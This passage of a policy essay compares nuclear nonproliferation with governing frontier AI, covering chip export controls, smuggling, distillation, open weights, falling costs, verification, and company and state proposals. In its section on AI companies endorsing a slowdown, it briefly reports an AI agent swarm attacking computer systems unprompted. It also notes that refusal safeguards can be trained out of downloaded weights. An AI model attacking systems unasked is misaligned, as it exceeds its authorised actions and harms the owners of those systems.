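| 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | starts only if the programme is quick |
| 30 | 20.9 | 12.5 | starts either way |

Canada could build a bomb but hardly wanted one, so controls on it would probably have achieved nothing. Controls did not stop Pakistan, which kept pursuing a bomb despite losing aid and having a reprocessing plant cancelled. They may have made a difference in Romania, which stopped buying sensitive technology from the West once the terms got stricter.

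Controls have the largest effect on the middle state, whose chance of getting a bomb falls from 70 per cent to zero because it never tries. They also reduce the determined state's chance, from 70 to 42 per cent. The example leaves out the extra cost of a longer programme, which would strengthen the effect. It also assumes that controls cause the delay, although Hymans would blame bad management for much of it and Kemp thinks most countries could build simple centrifuges.

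This also helps explain why the statistics are inconclusive. If controls make a large difference only to states with moderate demand, their average effect across all countries will be small, because most countries are like Canada. To find the effect, a researcher would have to compare moderate-demand states that faced strict controls with those that didn't. Fifteen starts are too few for that comparison, even if anyone could measure *z*.

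How much the regime achieved therefore depends on how many states were in the middle. Ten have built a bomb. By the codings Miller uses, another ten have pursued one since 1954 without getting it: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia explored the idea and went no further. If all of these had succeeded, twenty-four states would have built a bomb, close to the top of Kennedy's range. Some would surely have stopped anyway, as Australia did, or failed through their own disorganisation. But the list leaves out governments that never looked into a bomb because they trusted an American guarantee or feared sanctions, since they had no nuclear weapons activity to record.

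## Chips, model weights and know-how compared with nuclear materials

Controls on the supply of nuclear technology slowed some weapons programmes because every bomb requires fissile material, which is hard to make and impossible to copy. A government that wanted to confine frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) to a few holders would need to control something similarly essential and hard to make or copy.

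Machines print tiny circuits onto silicon to make the chips that a frontier model needs. Engineers use data centres full of these chips to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

### Six inputs

| Input | Scarcity | Suppliers | Detectability | Ease of copying | Does use consume it? |
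|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material, for comparison | very scarce | a few states | radiation and traces, if inspectors are near | none, each kilogram takes the same work | yes, in a bomb |
| Advanced chips | short supply, but made by the million | very few | poor singly, better in large clusters | very hard without a leading factory | no, but they become outdated |
| Chip-making machines | very scarce | one for the most advanced | good, since they are few and large | extremely hard | no |
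| Data centres | limited by money, chips and power | many builders | good for the largest | easy for anyone with chips and power | no |
| Model weights | none once someone publishes them | a few companies at the frontier | almost none | trivial and exact | no |
| Algorithms | little | many laboratories | almost none | easy, by reading or hiring | no |
| Skilled people | moderate | many countries and companies | their jobs are visible, their knowledge is not | slow, by training others | no |

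The best place to restrict AI is the start of its supply chain, where chip suppliers are more concentrated than nuclear suppliers ever were. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) explain in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia similarly dominates chip design.

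Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are the equipment and the model's weights are the product. But a centrifuge plant has to enrich more uranium for every bomb, while a company can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes. A thief who takes 25 kg of uranium-235 has enough for about one bomb, but one who takes a model's weights can keep the model permanently and give copies to others.

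Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a frontier model at once. Someone with a few hundred chips could run only a tiny fraction of that number. Controlling chips therefore limits how much people can do with a model, even after they have its weights.

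Data centres are expensive but quick to build. A typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest frontier facility so far took around four months to build, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale centre would take twelve. So construction won't delay a country for long if it gets hold of the chips.

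Algorithms and people are the hardest inputs to restrict. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its secrecy. Ord expects that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security. AI companies have far weaker security, and their researchers can change employers.

### How the United States restricts chips

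The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. For years, Chinese companies could get around the ban by renting the same chips in other countries' data centres. Uranium enriched abroad still has to travel to the buyer, but a customer in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia to train a model over the internet.

On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting remote access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from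 indirect access* (2026). Chinese companies need a licence to use large clusters abroad, with a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

The rule also requires licences for selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the licences and that sellers must look into who owns or controls their customers. Export officials handling nuclear goods ask similar questions about buyers.

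The evidence of chip smuggling is fairly good. Stewart of Epoch AI reports that Chinese trade data show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the recorded prices of $80,000 to $150,000 each, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 21,000 to 40,000 servers. The mismatch fits known smuggling cases, though it doesn't prove diversion. American officials also suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, has diverted chips to China.

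Chips come in whole units, like fuel assemblies, so inspectors could in principle count them without the measurement error that makes material hard to account for at reprocessing plants. No international inspectors do so now, and there are many chips to count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If 1 per cent of those went missing, they would be enough for about 27 clusters at the rule's threshold.

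The new rule seems to be having some effect. The News International reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, may have to delay its next flagship model from November to early 2027 or later. But two companies over a few weeks are thin evidence, and a determined customer could try renting several small clusters under different names.

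Competition among suppliers undermined nuclear controls, but in AI chips it has so far been weak. Huawei makes AI chips in China, but its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Epoch AI estimates. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to. Competitors usually do catch up under such controls, but the gap is still large.

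### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's model without getting its weights. In distillation, the company sends the model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. AI companies openly distill their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid customers from distilling them.

A company that sells access to its model risks customers using the outputs to train their own models (distillation), much as a reactor exporter risks a customer extracting plutonium from the used fuel. The exporter can ask for the fuel back, but OpenAI and Anthropic have instead tightened their systems for detecting and blocking suspicious customers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, though that figure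 doesn't show how many others got through.

Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), thinks the United States probably can't stop distillation altogether. But distillation replaces only part of the training process, and the rest still takes a lot of computing, so he favours cutting Chinese companies off from American chips. Restricting chips and limiting distillation work best together, because a company without chips can do less with the model answers it has collected.

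### Weights that nobody can recall

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, and then posted its weights for anyone to download. The White House said that Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories. If so, controls failed to keep either the chips or the data from Moonshot.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can remove those safeguards fairly easily by training the model a little further. The developer also can't withdraw copies that are on other people's machines.

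On 12 June last summer, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The result was clumsy, but it was possible because the weights were still on computers under Anthropic's control, whereas no government could have had K3 switched off in this way.

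K3 is too large for a laptop, so most users have to rent chips in a data centre, where a government may have some influence over the owner. This dependence on data centres may not last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

### When the barrier gets cheaper

The gas centrifuge weakened nuclear controls by making enrichment plants so small and cheap that, Kemp argued, nearly any country could build one. Falling costs could weaken controls on AI in a similar way, and much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for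 about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today. If training costs also fell 13-fold a year, the cost after *n* years would be $1 billion ÷ 13ⁿ. A slower decline would leave it much higher.

| Annual fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
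|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $77 million | $5.9 million | $455,000 |
| 4.7-fold | $213 million | $45 million | $9.6 million |
| 2-fold | $500 million | $250 million | $125 million |

In the top row, three years from now a small firm could pass a barrier that only large companies and governments can pass today, while in the bottom row the barrier would still keep out nearly everyone.

The 13-fold figure may be a poor guide to training costs, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models. A company can make a model cheap to run by distilling it from a larger one, but someone has to train the larger one first. Some of the fall may also come from prices that start high while only one company offers a given level of performance. The annual decline slows from 75-fold when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold two years later.

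Direct estimates for training are much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing needed for a fixed capability falls about 10-fold a year, but that figure is the median of estimates ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method unreliable. The top of that range is hard to believe, because at 400-fold a year the billion-dollar model would cost about $16 after three years.

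Newcomers may also benefit less than the leaders do from better algorithms. By an earlier estimate, such algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements on small models and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at that scale. The largest single source of improvement was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the older design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better level. The advantage grows with the amount of computing, so a laboratory with few chips gets less of it. The experiments used models far smaller than today's, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

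The assumption could also fail in the other direction. Someone who downloads K3 pays nothing to train it, so training costs are no longer a barrier to anything K3 can already do. They still have to pay to run it, but Roodman and Bye found that this cost is falling fast.

### Denying a capability or keeping a lead

Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. A joint American and British assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Researchers at DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, estimated internally that their company was three to six months behind and could fall nine months behind if it lost all access to distillation.

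A gap of several months between US and Chinese models can look small when expressed as a percentage of performance. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent in Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its own index since September 2024, so a seven-month gap is about 8 points. That is about 5 per cent of the 152 points that GPT-5.2, a leading model, scored in December 2025.

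A steady lag of seven months is a success if the controls are meant to keep the leader ahead of a rival, and the leader can maintain it indefinitely. But if the controls are meant to keep others from ever having a particular capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, they fail seven months after the leader acquires it.

Published weights shorten the time further. Since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If a company developed a dangerous capability in January and these averages held, anyone could download a model with the same capability in May. By the following January such a model might run on a home computer. The averages are for general ability, so a particular skill could spread faster or slower.

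Nuclear controls mostly aim to deny a fixed capability. A simple bomb of the kind South Africa built in 1979 would still transform a country's position today, so a state can get most of the benefit from its first bomb, without catching up with the American arsenal. Controls that delay that first bomb by ten years have achieved a lot. AI models become outdated much faster, and even one from 2024 is of little use to a government competing with the frontier.

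Keeping up with the frontier also gets more expensive, even as matching older capabilities gets cheaper. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though much of that goes on serving customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that the hardest new tasks tend to need long outputs, which makes them expensive to run. Limits on chips should therefore do more to preserve a lead than to keep any given capability from spreading. A delay of a few months can still help if people use it, for example, to fix software flaws before attackers get a model that can find them.

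### Whether nonproliferation is the wrong frame

Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear technology is a poor model for governing AI, for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few. AI also has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that governments can reliably keep from others. And its value rises gradually with performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't. They would rather govern AI through standards bodies and sector regulators, like those for aviation and medicines.

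The first objection is strong. Refusing someone a centrifuge costs the world economy almost nothing, but refusing chips affects hospitals, banks and universities as well as weapons laboratories. The second is right about weights and algorithms but too sweeping about chips, which Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to rent or smuggle and apparently can't replace. The third is a good argument against trying to freeze the number of holders, but it is weaker when applied to a specific danger. In June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn said it was uncertain whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real risk. A year later McGuire described Mythos-level models as able to hack companies autonomously, so at least one comparable danger has become concrete.

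Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that chips, like fissile material, are a finite physical input, but see few other important similarities. They argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use, because enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing used fuel have no peaceful purpose. In practice the line is less clear, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to bomb grade, and some reprocessing plants recover plutonium for civilian reactors. Inspectors can still measure enrichment, however, and uranium at 90 per cent is alarming wherever they find it. An AI model is harder to judge in this way because the same model may help design either a medicine or a poison, depending on the user.

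Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI and concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and arms races, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. Hatz also considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

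This is a sensible but limited defence. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so most were presumably written by people who thought there were lessons to draw. A comparison can also help people think without being evidence that any policy would work. The more practical part of the review concerns what inspectors could check. In one of the reviewed works, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. In another, Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

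## What AI holders could offer or threaten the states they exclude

Limits on chips can preserve a lead, but excluded states can choose whether to accept the limits, smuggle chips, build their own factories or turn to a rival supplier. Most states without nuclear weapons accepted their position because they got something in return and lost little by it. Several recent proposals are meant to reproduce that arrangement for AI.

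### What the proposals copy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, aim nonproliferation at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The United States and China, which is not among the excluded states, would restrain each other by threatening sabotage, much as nuclear rivals threaten retaliation. Both would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing each sale and recording every resale. A chip could also estimate which country it is in by timing signals from several known points, and stop working unless a trusted authority kept renewing its permission to run.

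*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that copies the NPT's rule on exports. A state could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency had found that it complied with common safeguards on frontier AI. Belfield expects the threat of refusal to work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. Only five producers would have to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

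Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace and proposes a similar bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, withhold the means of building it from states that refused to join, and share its benefits, including with poorer countries.

Other proposals would bind the holders too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide cap on the computing used to train any one model, enforced partly through the chips themselves. This is closer to an arms control treaty than to the NPT, because no one would be exempt from the cap.

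### Whether the holders agree

On 12 September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of one another. The first was Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to.

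Elon Musk of SpaceX said Amodei was right, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

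At the end of the month, President Trump and representatives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the commitment's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the text concentrates on internal controls and independent audits. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) calls the standards voluntary.

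The companies agreed quickly on a principle and on being monitored. Agreeing on how fast to go is harder, because each company gains if only the others slow down. The nuclear suppliers likewise agreed quickly on most of their guidelines but not on full-scope safeguards.

Amodei also accepts that American companies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China, which has averaged about seven months by Epoch AI's measure. If they worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, China would catch up after fourteen months. At three-quarters speed, it would take twenty-eight. Either way, American progress would be delayed by a total of seven months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. On these numbers, the democracies cannot get that much time without China's cooperation. The calculation may understate the time available, though, because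 Chinese developers learn partly from American models and might slow down if they had less to copy.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors would be hardest. He also welcomes a new American–Chinese hotline for reporting incidents. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature.

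In the same essay, though, he wants the United States to keep its export controls, and here the nuclear comparison fails. The Soviet Union already had the bomb when it helped write the NPT, and the treaty protected its position. Washington is asking China to restrain itself and help restrain others while trying to keep it from getting the chips it needs to catch up. Belfield replies that the current controls cut China off, whereas a Secure Chips Agreement would at least give it a way to earn access. That would be a real offer, but Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because China is angry about the controls and the West fears espionage.

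China can also undermine an agreement it hasn't joined. Coe and Vaynman think the same danger drove the superpowers to collude. Moonshot lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which is already a more generous offer to excluded states than any the Soviet Union made to its clients.

### Waiting until both sides are vulnerable

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its plan for international control of atomic energy failed. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued in 2025 that the NPT was not possible until the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Nuti's account of the early 1960s suggests the same. Limits are hard to agree on when the leading state feels safe, because it has little reason to accept them and the states behind it have little reason to accept a freeze that keeps them there.

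Hendrycks and colleagues think the vulnerability already exists in AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival would first spy on the project, then covertly corrupt its training, then launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities, and want each side to know in advance what the other would treat as an escalation.

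The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" is a little misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to punish an attack that has already happened, which is hard to mistake. In the AI version, they threaten a project that isn't finished, so it is more like Israel's raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. A government would have to judge from outside whether a rival's next training run would be decisive, and if it waited too long, it might be unable to stop it. That gives it a reason to strike early, whereas a state with missiles safe in submarines can wait.

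The nuclear record on sabotage isn't encouraging either. Stuxnet's effect was modest and temporary, and Iraq committed to a bomb only after Israel had destroyed its reactor. A company can build a large data centre in months, and once it has copied a finished model elsewhere, bombing the original data centre achieves little. Losing tens of thousands of scarce chips might set the company back for longer than losing the building. Even so, the threat of sabotage probably works better as leverage for inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want, than as a permanent arrangement. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

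It also offers nothing to most countries. Brazil and Nigeria, for example, could not sabotage an American AI project and have none that others would need to sabotage.

### Why exclusion could cost more

States without nuclear weapons have given up less than it might seem. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that these weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for forcing concessions. Among the more than 200 coercive threats in their data, those made by nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those made by other states. Hardly anyone believes that a government would use a nuclear weapon to win a limited dispute. Mexico could therefore live next to a nuclear superpower without having to give in to it in every dispute.

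Advanced AI may give its holders power that is much easier to use than nuclear weapons. A cyberattack can be small, reversible and hard to trace, so a threat to launch one is more believable than a nuclear threat. Economic power doesn't require threats. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees. If they do, a country's output would depend partly on how many chips it could use to run them.

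Falling behind may also be more dangerous with AI than with nuclear weapons. The essay *Please don't win the AI race* points out that the Soviet Union was safe even when its arsenal was far smaller than the American one, because it could still destroy American cities. A superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, might remove that safety. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that could find submarines in the open ocean, locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work. They call the result a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could do as it liked with the rest.

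Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. This is a good question about the present lead, and nobody has answered it very well. The usual answer is that AI could take over AI research. If that made the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader would make nearly six years of progress, at the old rate, in seven months. Such a speedup is very uncertain, since experiments would still need chips and time. But governments deciding whether to accept exclusion will consider the possibility, and it frightens people more than a lead of a few points on a benchmark.

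There is a more ordinary reason for demand to be stronger. Canada hardly wanted a bomb, but it certainly wants AI. Let *b* be the civilian value of a technology and *f* the share of that value which a state still gets if it stays out of the club of holders. With *z*, *c* and *d* as before (the military value, the cost and the penalty), holders have to make up a gap of

(1 − *f*)*b* + *z* − *c* − *d*

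before abstaining is worthwhile. With *z* at 10, *c* at 4 and *d* at 2:

| Civilian value (*b*) | Holders share all of it | Nine-tenths | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, something like nuclear power | 4 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 50, a general-purpose technology | 4 | 9 | 29 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The nuclear-weapon states could share little of the peaceful technology promised in Article IV and still lose few members, but AI holders who shared as little would lose more than a few.

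### Sharing the use without the model

AI holders can control what they share more closely than nuclear suppliers can. A company can let people in another country use a model while keeping the weights at home, and it can refuse a request for help with a pathogen while answering one about a medicine. Russia does something similar when it supplies a reactor with fuel for its whole operating life, so that the buyer needs no enrichment plant. Chips that need a renewable licence give the seller more control, because it can disable them from abroad by refusing to renew, which the seller of an ordinary reactor can't do.

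An excluded state will also notice that holders can switch off the models it uses. When Anthropic turned off two models worldwide in June 2026, a government whose hospitals or tax office depended on them would have had no say. Under one of Belfield's suggestions, the chips for a large training run would start only after several governments had approved it. This would replace one country's control with a veto shared by several. Such a veto might be the most valuable thing holders could offer, and they may be reluctant to offer it for the same reason.

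Belfield acknowledges that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could still resent the arrangement. Their complaint would be the same one India made about the NPT.

An abstaining state also needs protection from those that don't abstain. Holders could promise to defend its networks and warn it early of flaws their models find. This promise would be easier to believe than a nuclear guarantee because network attacks are frequent, so an ally could see whether its protector helped, instead of guessing what an American president would do in a nuclear war. But good protection requires deep access to the ally's systems, which the protector might use to spy.

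### Whether anyone could catch a cheat

The NPT's inspectors have a physical substance to look for. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, including whistleblowers, resident auditors, search warrants and AI systems that review a laboratory's code. One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is the right to short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no government has ever used.

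The main problem is detecting small experiments. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips, too few to detect reliably. Promising ideas then need larger tests, which are easier to detect. Scher puts the number of people able to push the frontier at perhaps tens of thousands, few enough to watch. Watching them becomes less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because AI systems are much easier to copy and hide than people.

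Better algorithms would also make any fixed cap on training obsolete, as Al Ramiah and colleagues accept, so they want experts to keep revising it. A cap of 10²⁵ operations, a figure common in regulatory proposals, would have to fall to 10²¹ after four years to go on blocking the same capability if the computing needed for that capability fell 10-fold a year. That is about the amount of computing in the small experiments Scher calls undetectable. If the computing needed only halved each year, the cap would take more than thirteen years to fall that far. Estimates of the real rate cover that range and more, so a cap could be enforceable for a few years or for a good deal longer.

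This makes it important to decide how an agreement ends. Finke looked at treaties on weapons and the environment, including the NPT, and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Their exit terms mainly cover a single member that wants to leave. Finke recommends a fixed term for limits on AI, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A member could withdraw in an emergency on four months' notice, roughly the time in which an outsider could build a rival data centre.

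A fixed term would also help the excluded states, which would keep the kind of leverage that NPT members gave up in 1995. States that agree to stay behind in AI would be wise to insist on a date when the holders must seek their agreement again.

### A few holders, some of them companies

Having fewer holders reduces the risk of accidents. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting a catastrophically dangerous model escape or leak. With five holders, the chance of at least one escape or leak is about 10 per cent a year. With fifty, it is 64 per cent. Fewer holders also make agreement easier, since an agreement among fifty could fail because of the least careful of them. These are the usual arguments for nonproliferation, and they don't assume that the holders are especially wise.

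By the same sum, the risk with a single holder is 2 per cent, but that covers only accidents, not what a holder might do on purpose when nobody can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a strategic monopoly could use AI surveillance to make a dictatorship permanent, and that a first mover's advantage might last indefinitely. Nuclear weapons never gave their owners that kind of hold over their own citizens. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it fell apart. Having several holders gives some protection if they are independent enough to check one another, so the safest number is probably small but larger than one.

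Some holders are companies, which treaties between states do not bind directly. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the laboratories' chief executives to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The harm from releasing a model would come later, through other people's misuse, but in both cases one person decides. Some nuclear-armed states require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to order a first strike.

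AI companies want customers because they earn more when more people use their models, whereas none of the nine nuclear-armed states sells warheads. This should make exclusion less severe for countries that can pay, at least while a company gains more from selling access to its best model than from keeping it to itself.

They also profit from having few competitors. Many people, as well as Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), asked what the companies stood to gain from their September warnings. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to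 slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Motives don't settle whether the warnings are true. Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse. His better objection, in Karpf (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is to Amodei's comparison of the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. By November Amodei was proposing a law that would require evaluators and limit the pace of development, which partly answers this objection about enforcement.

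Amodei says that some kinds of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support, since competition law is meant to stop leading firms from agreeing to hold back. A law that exempted agreements to slow down could also entrench those firms by helping them keep newcomers out, unless Congress wrote it to allow coordination on pace but forbid shutting out competitors.
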